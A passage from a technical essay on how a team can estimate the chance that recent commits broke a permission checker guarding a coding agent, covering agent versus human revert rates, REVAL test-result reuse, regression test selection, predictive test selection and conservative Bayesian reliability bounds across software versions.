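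| | Pull requests with a potential breaking change | 11.3% | 21.18% |

The human revert rate is 11.5 percent in one study and between 0.90 and 1.6 percent in the other. Part of the difference comes from the unit, since a pull request with several commits has more chances to go wrong than a single commit. The breaking-change figures show the same effect within a single study. Kraishan's method probably also contributes. He searched for revert messages in later commits to the file each pull request changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone someone else's work. Using 11.5 percent in the formula as a rate per commit would imply that practically every commit gap contains a regression.

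Reverts are also an imperfect sign of regressions. Developers may undo a change because they no longer want the feature, and they often repair a regression with a new commit instead of a revert.

SZZ-style comparisons measure defects more directly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans. The agents' share of bug-inducing pull requests was lower in each of the four periods studied, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where it was negligible in size. Khosravani and Mockus looked at the commit immediately before a human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code had made that commit a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. The ratios for OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56. This measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, which could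 make the agents look better than they are.

None of this supports the idea that AI-written commits are generally more likely to break things. It doesn't show that they are safer either, because nobody assigned the work at random. Developers may give agents simpler tasks, and the pull request studies cover only or mainly changes that people had accepted. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and agents have changed a lot since. His finding that Codex and Devin fall on opposite sides of the human rate suggests that a team should measure the agent it uses instead of relying on an average for all agents.

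The rate also depends on what happens before the commit. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI, using records of many of the working sessions. In 15 of 105 instances of code generation, the agent made an error and corrected it before committing. Eight of those errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three were failures to update a test after a correct change. Studies of commit history cannot detect these errors. If the same agent worked without running tests, some of them would presumably end up in commits, and p would rise even though the agent was no worse at programming.

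Agents also affect n. Suppose a team adopts an agent that halves the risk per commit, p, to 0.25 percent but triples the number of commits in 12 days to 540. The chance of at least one regression rises from 59 to 74 percent. A gate schedule that was adequate for human developers may therefore be too infrequent for agents, even if each agent commit is less risky.

### Estimating p from a team's own gate failures

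Since rates differ so much between projects, a team's own records are usually the best source. The team lists its past gate runs, sets aside failures that were due to flaky tests or a faulty test machine, and traces each remaining failure to the commit that introduced it. Git has a command for this, called bisect, which tests a version halfway between the last good one and the first known bad one and keeps halving the range. For a gap of 60 commits, this takes about six test runs. The estimate is then:

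estimated p = commits that introduced a regression ÷ all commits the gate runs covered

Suppose the permission checker's team ran its full gate 40 times last year, once every 60 commits, and traced the failures to 12 of the 2,400 commits. The estimated p is 12 ÷ 2,400, or 0.5 percent.

Twelve events are not many, so the estimate needs an uncertainty interval. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small proportions, and Khosravani and Mockus use it for their hand-checked samples. With N commits and an estimate p̂, its 95 percent limits are:

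(p̂ + z²/2N ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) ÷ (1 + z²/N), where z = 1.96

For 12 regressions in 2,400 commits, the interval is 0.29 to 0.87 percent per commit. With these limits, the formula gives a 40 to 79 percent chance of at least one regression in 180 commits.

A shorter history makes the estimate much less certain. Three regressions in 600 commits also give an estimate of 0.5 percent, but the interval for p runs from 0.17 to 1.46 percent, so the chance of at least one regression in 180 commits could be from 26 to 93 percent. Even if the gate had found no regressions in 600 commits, the evidence would be weak, because the upper 95 percent limit for p would still be about 0.5 percent, which again gives 59 percent for the current gap.

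These intervals assume independent commits, so the real uncertainty is larger if bad commits cluster. The team can check for clustering in the same records. If p is 0.5 percent and commits are independent, about 26 percent of gate runs spaced 60 commits apart should fail, or roughly ten of the 40. If all 12 bad commits fell into four of those runs, the independence assumption fits badly, and the team could estimate the chance of a regression per run instead. Four runs in 40 is one in ten, and the current gap is as long as three ordinary gaps between runs, so the chance that it contains a regression would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent.

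Developers will have repaired some regressions between gate runs, and those never appear in the gate's record. An estimate from gate failures therefore already allows for some repairs, and also applying the *T-Evos* repair times would count them twice. The team should also check whether the past year resembles the last 12 days. If an agent wrote most of the recent commits and people wrote most of the earlier ones, estimating the two rates separately would be better, even though the intervals will be wider.

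A bigger problem is that the gate counts only the regressions its tests detect. If the tests catch half of all regressions, an observed rate of 0.5 percent per commit means a true rate of 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of 180 commits broke something rises from 59 to 84 percent. Deleting half the tests would probably lower a team's estimate of p without making the software any safer. CrowdStrike's twelve test cases would have added nothing to this count, because they all passed with the fault in place.

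The gate's own record does not show what share of regressions it misses. The team can find some of these by tracing bug reports and incidents to the commits that caused them and counting the commits that the gate had passed. It can also insert faults into a copy of the program and count how many the gate catches, a technique called mutation testing. However, bug reports and incidents reveal only the faults that somebody ran into, and inserted faults may be easier to detect than the ones developers introduce by accident.

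For the permission checker, 59 percent is a rough estimate of the chance that at least one of the 1,200 tests would fail if the team ran them today. This estimate does not include the risk of regressions that those tests cannot detect.

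## Reusing a pass when nothing it depends on has changed

The 59 percent estimate covers the gate as a whole and doesn't account for which tests run which code. Most tests run only part of a program. One of the permission checker's 1,200 tests might check how the checker formats its log and never run any of the 90 changed functions. If the team can show that nothing this test depends on has changed, it can keep the old pass without estimating how often commits break things.

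### The formal argument

In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi formalizes this argument for code review. A reviewer reports a fault, a developer repairs it, and several versions later someone needs to know whether the repair still holds. The same reasoning applies to any test result.

Alenezi divides a program into units, which are its functions and the values defined at the top level of its files, such as constants. Each file also has a unit for the list of names it defines, so adding a function counts as a change even if no existing function differs. A claim about a fault then consists of:

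- a status: fixed, present or undetermined
- the revision rₐ on which the checks ran
- the checks W and their outcomes ρ
- the footprint F, meaning the units on which the checks depended
- the fingerprint φ, which holds the text of each unit in F as it was at rₐ

The claim is valid at a later revision r if its status is not undetermined and

text of u in r = φ(u), for every unit u in F

Otherwise the claim is stale.

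The first premise of Proposition 1 in the paper is that each check is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same outcome under the same conditions. The second is that F is complete, meaning any revision with the same text as rₐ for every unit in F gives the same outcomes. If both premises hold and the claim is valid at r, running W again on r would reproduce ρ, and therefore the same status.

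Because the claim is valid, r and rₐ have the same text for everything in F. Because F is complete, the checks have the same outcomes on both. The status depends only on those outcomes, so it is also the same.

The proof is short because the completeness premise already contains most of the conclusion. The logic is sound, but a team that wants to use it has to establish completeness for its own tests. This is the hard part, because F is a recorded list and a test's actual footprint may include things that nobody recorded.

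The proposition also says nothing about whether the checks are any good. CrowdStrike's twelve test cases could have met both premises.

### How the premises fail

Randomness is the simplest reason a test can give different results on the same code. Suppose one of the permission checker's tests generates 100 random commands, and the checker wrongly allows one command in 10,000. The test will pass in about 99 runs out of 100 on the same faulty version. The team can make the test repeatable by recording the seed, the number the program uses to generate its random choices, but the old pass then covers only those 100 commands.

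The clock causes a similar problem. A test might give the agent a permission that expires on 31 December and check that the agent can use it. In January the test will fail, even though the text of every unit in F is unchanged.

The record is incomplete when a test depends on something outside the recorded units. The checker might read a machine setting that switches it to a permissive mode. An administrator can change that setting without changing the code, much as Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database. Another test might query a server on the company network for a list of backup folders. If someone edits that list, the old pass no longer shows what the checker would do.

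Reflection, in which a program inspects itself or picks its own parts by name while running, is harder to notice. Suppose the checker loads every rule file in a folder, and a developer adds a file with a rule that allows deletions in temporary directories. The old functions and files are unchanged, so the fingerprints match, but the checker now gives different answers. The units that list each file's names don't reveal the change, because the new rule is in a new file.

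Alenezi states that the method cannot trace these kinds of dependencies and that they require a fallback, either comparing whole files or re-running the checks at every revision. Comparing whole files would not help with the clock or a remote server, since no file in the project changes. Even with re-runs at every revision, a pass can be out of date, because the server's list can change on a day without commits.

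### The procedure, step by step

Alenezi's procedure, REVAL, puts the proposition into practice. Applied to a team's test suite, it would work as follows:

1. Run each test under a tracer, a tool that logs which functions execute, and record those functions, the top-level values they read and the list of names in each file involved.
2. Store a fingerprint of every recorded unit, together with the commit and the outcome.
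3. After a change, compare the fingerprints with the current commit. The comparison must use the merged version, because changes that passed separately can fail together.
4. If every fingerprint matches, keep the outcome and continue to cite the commit on which the test ran.
5. If any fingerprint differs, run the test again and record its dependencies afresh, since the new code may call functions that the old code did not.
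6. If the last outcome was undetermined, or the test depends on something the tracer cannot follow, run it again regardless of the fingerprints.

Suppose this comparison shows that 420 of the permission checker's 1,200 tests depend on at least one changed unit. The team runs those 420 on the current commit and carries over the other 780 passes from 12 days ago. An accurate safety review would give both numbers, because only the 780 carried-over passes rely on the premises. If one of the changed functions is the command splitter, which almost every test uses, the team can carry over few passes.

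REVAL compares source text, so reformatting a function triggers a re-run. A tool can avoid this by comparing compiled code, which omits comments and layout.

### The parse_quantity example

Alenezi illustrates the procedure with a small function, parse_quantity, that turns text into a number. A reviewer notices that it accepts "-3", although it should accept only positive quantities. The table covers four later revisions of the function and compares three ways of deciding whether the fault is gone.

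| Revision | What changed | Is the fault present? | Commented line has changed | Test "-3" only | Test "-3", "0" and "7", re-run when stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Reviewer comments | Yes | Open | Fail | Fail |
| r₁ | Code reformatted | Yes | Resolved | Fail | Fail |
| r₂ | Negative numbers rejected, zero accepted | Yes, for zero | Resolved | Pass | Fail |
| r₃ | Correct check moved to a helper function | No | Resolved | Pass | Pass |
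| r₄ | Helper accepts zero again | Yes, for zero | Resolved | Pass | Fail |

The rule based on the commented line treats the fault as resolved once that line no longer appears in its original form. It therefore wrongly marks the fault as resolved at r₁, where the developer changed only the layout, and does not reverse that result at any later revision.

REVAL reruns the checks at r₄ because the tracer recorded the helper at r₃ and the helper's text has since changed. The text of parse_quantity is the same at both revisions, so a team that watched only this function would keep the pass from r₃.

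However, re-running a test is not enough if the test is too weak. If "-3" were the only test, REVAL would also run it again at r₄, and it would pass, so the conclusion would still be wrong even though the evidence was fresh.

### What the REVAL study found

To test the procedure, Alenezi wrote 12 small Python programs, each with a fault, a review comment and six or seven hidden checks that define a full repair. Scripts then generated revision histories with partial repairs, full repairs, unrelated edits and changes that brought the fault back. These histories produced 441 review concerns and 1,284 assessments after the original comment. Running all the hidden checks at every revision gave the correct status.

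The fault was still present in 631 of those assessments. The rule based on the commented line marked 460 of them as resolved, a false-resolution rate of 72.9 percent. A policy that stopped testing after the first success detected no recurrences. REVAL, with three checks per fault, had a false-resolution rate of 11 percent and detected 80.4 percent of recurrences.

Alenezi also compared REVAL with running the same checks at every revision. The two agreed in all 6,420 comparisons (the 1,284 assessments, repeated with five selections of checks), and REVAL needed 34 percent fewer test executions. Proposition 1 predicts this agreement, but the study was a weak test of that prediction because every check was deterministic and REVAL could trace everything the programs depended on.

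The remaining errors came from the checks. When the reviewer's example was the only check, 37 percent of the faults still present passed as fixed. With five checks, the rate fell to 2.6 percent. In a separate experiment, an AI agent wrote three checks for each program from the review comment and the original code, without seeing the hidden checks. Using these checks, REVAL had a false-resolution rate of 13 percent, measured against another independently written set.

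These percentages are not rates for real repositories. Alenezi chose how often each kind of edit occurred and designed the partial repairs to pass the reviewer's example, and both choices affect the results. The rule based on the commented line is also simplified and does not reproduce how GitHub or any other product decides that a comment is resolved.

Running fewer checks did not save time either. Each check took only about 0.044 milliseconds, and recording and comparing the dependencies made REVAL 3.3 times slower than running everything. Alenezi estimates that the two approaches would take the same time if each test took about 0.42 milliseconds. Many real tests take longer than that, but the study did not measure any.

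When REVAL tracked functions but not constants, it still agreed with full re-checking in 99.2 percent of cases, but it missed all 13 cases in which a changed constant had brought a fault back. The overall agreement rate stayed high because such cases were rare. This may be the most useful result for a safety review.

### Tracking functions, files or build targets

Regression test selection, the method behind pytest-testmon, applies the same reasoning to whole test suites and runs only the tests that a change could affect. Researchers call a selection method safe if it never leaves out an affected test. Tools differ in how finely they track dependencies. According to *Fine-Grained Assertion-Based Test Selection* (2024), the Java tool Ekstazi looks for changes class by class, while HyRTS uses a mix of classes and individual methods.

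Tracking dependencies at a finer level lets a team skip more tests but makes it easier to miss a dependency. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off on 500 commits from ten Python projects. It recorded which test files ran the changed code and compared three tools with that record.

| Tool | Level | Test files skipped | Testing time saved | Commits with no affected test missed |
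|---|---|---|---|---|
| EkstaP | File | 7.4% | 3.1% | 100% |
| BabelRTS | File | 28.4% | 22.0% | 76.6% |
| NameRTS | Mainly function | 69.9% | 45.6% | 99.6% |

EkstaP missed no affected tests but skipped very few tests, because loading one Python file often loads many others. The average test file loaded 83 percent of its project's source files, so almost any edit counted as a change to almost every test. BabelRTS skipped more tests, partly because it failed to detect some of these dependencies. For pylint, it missed affected tests in about half of the commits, because pylint loads plugins by name at run time.

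NameRTS, the authors' own tool, starts from the names a test uses. You often can't tell which function a name in a Python program refers to without running the program, so NameRTS assumes at first that a name could refer to anything defined under it. If a test uses the name "check", the tool includes every function called "check", then every name those functions use, and so on. This pulls in far too much, so for the 500 names that spread the furthest, NameRTS keeps only functions that the test called in an earlier run. It also removes some matches that the context rules out.

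NameRTS missed affected tests in two of the 500 commits. In pylint, an earlier test had left a result in shared memory, so a later test did not call a function it would otherwise have needed. Because the call was missing, NameRTS treated the test as independent of that function. In the documentation tool sphinx, an outside library called back into the project's code, and NameRTS does not analyse libraries.

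Two misses in 500 is a low rate, but misses can add up over a long gap. If the permission checker's team used such a tool after each of its 180 commits, and misses were independent and equally frequent, the chance of missing an affected test at least once would be about 51 percent. The chance of overlooking a regression would be much lower, because most affected tests would still pass. The study left out projects that need a network and commits that changed no Python source file, so its results don't cover remote servers or commits that change only a configuration file.

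Selecting tests by which files changed may not work for a trained model. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) applied a file-based selector to 48 updates that changed only the model's weights, not the training code. When the selector tracked source files, it chose no tests, even though accepting the update without testing was unsafe in half of the cases. Tracking the weight files instead made it choose every test for every update.

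Even running every affected test can miss a fault. Ruland and Lochau (2022), in *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*, distinguish tests that only reach changed code from tests whose output differs before and after the change. In their experiments with C programs, the second kind was far more effective at finding faults but took much more computing to generate. They also found that removing seemingly redundant tests almost always made later selection less effective. A test that duplicates another on the current version may be the only one that detects a fault in a later version.

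### Build caches

Build tools apply the same idea to targets, such as libraries, programs or groups of tests. Developers declare what each target depends on, and the tool uses these declarations to find which targets a change could affect. A target is usually coarser than a function, but it can include data and configuration files if developers declare them.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reuses test results. After developers merge their changes, Google periodically picks a version of its code and runs all the tests that changes since the previous cycle could have affected. The build tool, Bazel, also saves and reuses the results of individual steps. It assumes that builds are hermetic, meaning that the same version of the code always produces the same output.

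That assumption has failed at Google. A faulty compiler sometimes produced a bad file without reporting an error. Bazel saved the file, and later builds that reused it failed when combining it with the rest of the program. Running the build again straight away gave the same failure because it used the same saved file. The build could succeed once the saved file expired, or in another data centre with a different cache. A cache could preserve a lucky pass in the same way.

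It is therefore worthwhile to re-run tests occasionally even when nothing they depend on appears to have changed. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (2025) describes periodic builds, often nightly, that teams start simply because time has passed. Under Proposition 1, re-running a test whose fingerprints all match must give the same result. If the result does change, one of the premises must be false for that test. The permission checker's team could re-run a random 50 of the 780 tests whose passes it carried over. If all 50 passed, up to about 6 percent of the 780 might still fail, but the team would have some evidence for its premises instead of only assuming them.

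### Skipping tests that will probably pass

Predictive test selection instead relies on a model that learns from past test results which tests are likely to fail after a given change. The team skips the rest, even though a skipped test may well depend on the changed code.

Facebook, now Meta, described such a system in 2018. It halved the infrastructure cost of testing code changes while reporting more than 95 percent of individual test failures and more than 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one reported failure is enough to expose it.

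Later systems use other signals and goals. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) estimates how closely a test relates to a changed file from the project's directory structure. At Google, Kondareddy and colleagues built a model that ranks tests by how likely they are to have started failing. It uses simple facts such as past failures, the size of the change, and the distance between the test and the changed files in the dependency graph. Google can then run the highest-ranked tests about every 20 minutes, between the comprehensive cycles.

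The evaluation used three months of data containing about 20,000 faulty changes. Running the 25 percent of test and build targets that the model ranked highest found 85 percent of the faulty changes, compared with 56 percent for a random selection of the same size. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 to 37 minutes.

These are good results for ordinary development. If Meta's 99.9 percent applied to the permission checker, with 0.9 expected regressions in its gap, the team could expect to miss a regression in fewer than one in a thousand such gaps. But the team has several reasons not to put that number in a safety review.

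Almost any rule for skipping tests looks accurate when failures are rare. In Google's data, only about one in 16,000 pairings of a target with a test cycle was a breakage, so a model that always predicted a pass would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. In slides on its test results, Google calls it safe to skip a test if its outcome did not change. By that standard, skipping every test would have been safe for 96 percent of changes.

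The share of faulty changes detected is more informative, but changes that break many tests are easier to detect. A random quarter of all tests has a 94 percent chance of including at least one broken test if a change breaks ten, but only a 25 percent chance if it breaks one. Google's model was also better at finding changes that broke at least ten targets. Its training data excluded changes that broke only a few targets, because the researchers' automatic method for finding the cause of a failure is less reliable for those.

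The permission checker's most dangerous regression may break only one test, so Meta's 95 percent figure for individual failures is more relevant than its figure for faulty changes. Even the 95 percent is an average over all kinds of tests. A protection that has always worked has no history of failure, so a model that relies on past failures may give its test a low priority. That would be reasonable for finding most bugs quickly, but the most important test could go unrun for weeks.

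Past accuracy may also not last. Kondareddy and colleagues got better results from training on three weeks of data than on shorter or longer periods. If a coding agent has just taken over most of a team's work, recent history may predict poorly which tests the agent's commits will break.

Google backs up the predictions with comprehensive test cycles. The next cycle can still find a breakage the model misses, so a miss usually just delays detection. Google engineers have also proposed using the predictions to prepare releases, with comprehensive testing before anything reaches production. But the permission checker is already guarding the agent, so a regression that a skipped test would have caught can do harm until someone runs that test.

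## Carrying reliability statistics over to a changed version

The passes in a gate come from tests that somebody chose. Another kind of evidence counts how often a system has done its job, in the form "n demands, no failures". A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. For the permission checker, a demand is a command from the agent that the checker should refuse, and a failure is letting that command through. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the checker lets the next forbidden command through.

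Suppose the team tested the checker this way before the 180 commits, using 3,000 forbidden commands drawn at random from a collection that matches what the agent attempts in real use, and the checker refused them all.

### What 3,000 failure-free demands show

If the probability of failure on demand is q, the chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − q)^n. To find the 95 percent upper bound, the team looks for the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

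(1 − q)^3000 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A checker that fails more often than once in 1,000 demands would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing this record. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of demands.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table based on this reasoning from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. In the table, 95 percent confidence requires 3,000 failure-free demands at the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels, 30,000 at the third and 300,000 at the fourth. Confidence of 99 percent requires about one and a half times as many.

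The calculation assumes that the demands are a random sample of real use, that they are independent, and that the probability of failure stays constant. The gate's 1,200 tests are not a random sample, because developers picked them to cover particular cases, so dividing 3 by 1,200 would not give a valid bound on the probability of failure. An agent that searches for commands the checker lets through would also break the assumption of random demands.

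The bound also depends on the demands being independent. If the 3,000 demands were 300 different commands, each tried ten times, a checker that always gives the same answer to the same command would have passed only 300 separate trials, and the bound would be 0.01 instead of 0.001. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive bounds for failure-free records that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

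Daniels and Tudor object mainly to the assumption of a constant probability. They describe a program that adds 1 to a counter every time it runs. After 65,535, the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer, so it could succeed 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day.

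They accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A permission checker is fairly close to such an interlock if it judges each command separately, but not if it remembers earlier commands to detect a forbidden action spread over several steps.

### Keeping the whole record or none of it

The statistics do not support full reuse, in which the team keeps citing the bound of 0.001 unchanged after the 180 commits. If one of those commits changed the checker's default answer from "deny" to "allow", the current version might fail on most demands.

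One position is to discard all earlier reliability evidence when the software changes. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, attribute this position to IEC 61508. They say the standard accepts "proven in use" evidence, meaning a record of good performance in earlier service, only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Daniels and Tudor take a similar view of statistical testing, holding that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data, and that each new version needs its own test.

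A team that changes its software every day could never build up a record from real use under this rule. Suppose the agent attempts 250 forbidden commands a day. The checker would handle 3,000 of them in 12 days, but with 15 commits a day, each version would handle only about 17. Seventeen demands without a failure give a bound of 0.16. The team would also need logs that record which version handled each demand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, include the version in their example log for a safety monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned movement. They also find that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

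Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider it too harsh to reject the old record entirely. They argue that it is still relevant after a change, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But they agree that the old demands are no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. It is hard to work out how much less relevant the record has become.

Discarding all test evidence after each change loses the most when that evidence takes a long time to collect. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. Under this rule, a software update on the last day would reduce the total to zero.

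There are also good arguments for the rule. Nobody has to judge whether a change is small, which a manufacturer waiting to release a product is badly placed to do. In rare cases, a small change can also be disastrous. Daniels and Tudor cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change from how Ariane 4 used the software had catastrophic results. Bishop and colleagues put the new rocket's chance of being destroyed by its own control system at 100 percent. They also explain that engineers traditionally avoid changing critical functions because any change undermines confidence that was expensive to build. By making changes expensive, the rule reinforces this habit, but it may also discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults.

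For software like the permission checker, the dispute may not matter much. If the team has realistic commands that each take a tenth of a second to run, it can repeat all 3,000 in five minutes. Rejecting the old record entirely is then the better policy, because rerunning the commands is quick and requires no assumptions about the 180 commits. The case for reusing an old record is stronger when demands are rare, slow or dangerous to reproduce.

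### Adding up two doubts

A team that has some reason to think the new version is no worse than the old one can take a position between the two extremes. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much this belief can contribute to an assessment of the new version's reliability.

Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the old version's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.001. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that the new version's probability of failure is no higher than the old version's. This second confidence is usually written φ. If both beliefs are true, the new version also meets the bound of 0.001. There is a 5 percent chance that the belief about the old version is false and a 10 percent chance that the comparison is false, so the chance that at least one of them is false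 cannot exceed 15 percent. Therefore:

confidence in the new version ≥ φ − doubt about the old version = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

The 85 percent figure allows for the worst case, in which the two doubts never overlap. Assuming that they are independent would raise it only to 85.5 percent (0.95 × 0.90).

The calculation also does not limit how unreliable the new version could be in the remaining 15 percent of cases. If it failed on every demand in all of them, its expected probability of failure would be about 0.15, or 150 times the bound. A very small amount of new testing makes this much less likely. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with 99 percent confidence in the old version and a φ of 90 percent. The worst-case expected probability of failure is 0.11 before anyone tests the new version, 0.005 after ten failure-free demands, and 0.00104 after 1,000.

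However, no amount of testing brings it below 0.001 in this example, because the assessor hasn't said how much better than 0.001 either version might be. It can go lower if the assessor has some confidence that the old version never fails, which may be reasonable for very simple software.

### Why a good record makes "no worse" harder to satisfy

The subtraction works only if the assessor holds both beliefs on the same evidence. The 95 percent reflects the old version's record, so φ must too. An assessor who settled on a φ of 90 percent before seeing the record can't simply keep it, because every success of the old version raises the standard the new one must match.

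Suppose, for example, that each version is either good, with a probability of failure of 0.0001, or poor, with one of 0.01. At first the assessor gives the old version an even chance of being good. The new version has an 80 percent chance of being good, whatever the old one is like. If the old version is poor, the new one cannot be worse. If the old version is good, the new one is no worse only if it is good too. Therefore:

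φ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

The old version then completes 3,000 demands without a failure. A poor version would almost never do this, so the assessor can be practically certain that the old version is good. But φ has fallen to 0.80. If the assessor kept using the earlier value of 0.90, the subtraction would give about 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the bound of 0.001, when the correct figure is 80 percent.

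(Strictly speaking, the 95 percent from a failure-free test isn't a degree of belief either. It describes how rarely a worse system would produce such a record. The two happen to agree almost exactly if the assessor began by regarding every probability of failure between 0 and 1 as equally likely.)

A good record does not lower φ if the reason for expecting an improvement is unrelated to the old version's reliability. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can also trigger the protective action. The new system then fails only on demands that both the old system and the monitor miss, so it should be no worse than the old system, however reliable that was.

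### Conservative Bayesian inference

Subtracting doubts does not use tests on the new version. To combine those tests with the old record, an assessor needs Bayesian inference. This starts from a prior distribution, which here would state how likely every combination of reliabilities for the two versions was before the evidence came in. Hardly anyone could justify such a detailed prior, and an arbitrary one could make the result too optimistic.

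Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need to choose a single prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as φ and a confidence θ that each version meets some demanding target ε. Many priors fit those beliefs. The method updates all of them with the test records and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. In practice, mathematicians have worked out which prior gives the lowest confidence, so the assessor only has to apply a formula. That prior depends on the claim being assessed, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out, so a prior that is cautious about one claim may not be cautious about another.

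Salako and colleagues give formulas for several kinds of belief. Suppose the old version has completed n_A demands without a failure and the new version n_B. If the versions have failure probabilities x and y, the chance of both records is:

L(x, y) = (1 − x)^n_A × (1 − y)^n_B

If φ is greater than θ, and θ is greater than one half, the guaranteed confidence that the new version meets a bound p is:

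(φ + θ − 1) L(ε, ε) ÷ [(φ + θ − 1) L(ε, ε) + (1 − φ) L(0, p) + (φ − θ) L(p, p)]

Each term represents a situation that the stated beliefs allow, weighted by the chance that it would produce the observed records. In the L(ε, ε) term, both versions meet the target. In the L(0, p) term, the old version is perfect and the new one just misses the bound. In the L(p, p) term, both versions just miss it. The worst prior also includes a situation in which the old version always fails and the new one is good, but the formula omits it because a single success of the old version rules it out.

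### A new version of reactor protection software

In one of the paper's examples, the old version of a nuclear reactor's protection software has handled 100 demands without a failure. Its developers have built a new version with the same basic design methods but more advanced formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. The target ε is one failure in a million demands, and the assessor wants to claim a bound p of one in 10,000.

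The table applies the formula to this example for an assessor who starts with 70 percent confidence that each version meets the target. The new version has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The first row uses the old record from the paper, and the other rows show what longer records would add.

| Failure-free demands on the old version | Guaranteed confidence, φ = 80% | Guaranteed confidence, φ = 99% |
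|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 99% |
| 1 million | 71% | 99% |
| 10 million | Under 0.1% | 0.8% |

An assessor who relied only on the 10,000 new tests would have 86 percent confidence. The 100 old demands in the paper's example therefore add nothing, even with a φ of 99 percent. With a φ of 80 percent they make the result worse, because part of the new version's chance of being good came from the case where the old one was hopeless, and the old record has ruled that case out. Salako and colleagues found the same in their other examples. When the old record is short, their method needs more new tests than an assessment of the new version alone.

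A longer record helps if φ is high. Without the old record, the assessor would need about 21,200 new tests to reach 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 old demands and a φ of 99 percent, about 11,900 new tests are enough, so an old demand counts almost as much as a new one. With a φ of 80 percent, an old record of any length adds no more than a fraction of a percentage point to the assessor's confidence.

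In the last row, ten million successes of the old version remove nearly all confidence in the new one. This seemingly absurd result comes from the possibility that the old version is perfect and the new one just misses the bound. A very long record makes a perfect old version far more likely than one that fails once in a million demands, so this possibility outweighs the others. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief because experience would not normally support it, but nothing the assessor stated excludes it. The remedy is to look for evidence that does exclude it, or for a mistake in how the assessor translated the evidence into beliefs. They also warn against trying several sets of beliefs and keeping the one with the best result, a practice they call "unethical and dangerous".

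Bishop and colleagues write that if a team can convincingly show its changes did not reduce safety, it may treat the old record as if it belonged to the latest version, and any error will be pessimistic. This is true when the old record is used alone, but Littlewood and colleagues show that it can fail once the team adds tests of the new version, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

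In one example, the assessor's expected failure probability for the old version is about 0.001, and φ is 100 percent. The new version then passes 10,000 tests. Using the beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one gives an expected failure probability of about 0.00008, but the worst case is 0.00014. The worst case is higher because the changes may have turned what might have been a very unreliable program, which testing would quickly expose, into a moderately unreliable one. The new version would then be better, but its faults would be harder to find by testing.

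### A self-driving car in winter and summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car, counting driving scenarios instead of demands. The car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each period, and 90 percent confident that it does no worse in the warmer months. The claim is that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.

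The paper reports a guaranteed confidence of 0.844 with 200 failure-free scenarios from the warmer months alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months raises this to about 0.90, where it levels off. The paper estimates that these 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper omits its proof, and the 2021 formula gives about 0.85 for the same inputs, not 0.90. The prior that produces 0.85 meets every condition stated in the paper, so 0.90 cannot be the guaranteed minimum unless the calculation used another condition. Under the 2021 formula, confidence also peaks at about 2,200 old scenarios and then declines, rather than levelling off. The exchange rate is more robust, since the same formula makes the 1,000 old scenarios worth about 160 new ones to an assessor who would otherwise consider only the warmer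 months.

The example also changes only the environment, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. "No worse" is much easier to defend when the car's software stays the same, because its chance of failing in heavy rain at night is then the same in both periods and only the frequency of such scenarios differs. Fewer difficult scenarios then mean fewer failures overall. A commit can change the chance of failure in any scenario, including the easy ones, so the permission checker has no equivalent of the weather statistics.

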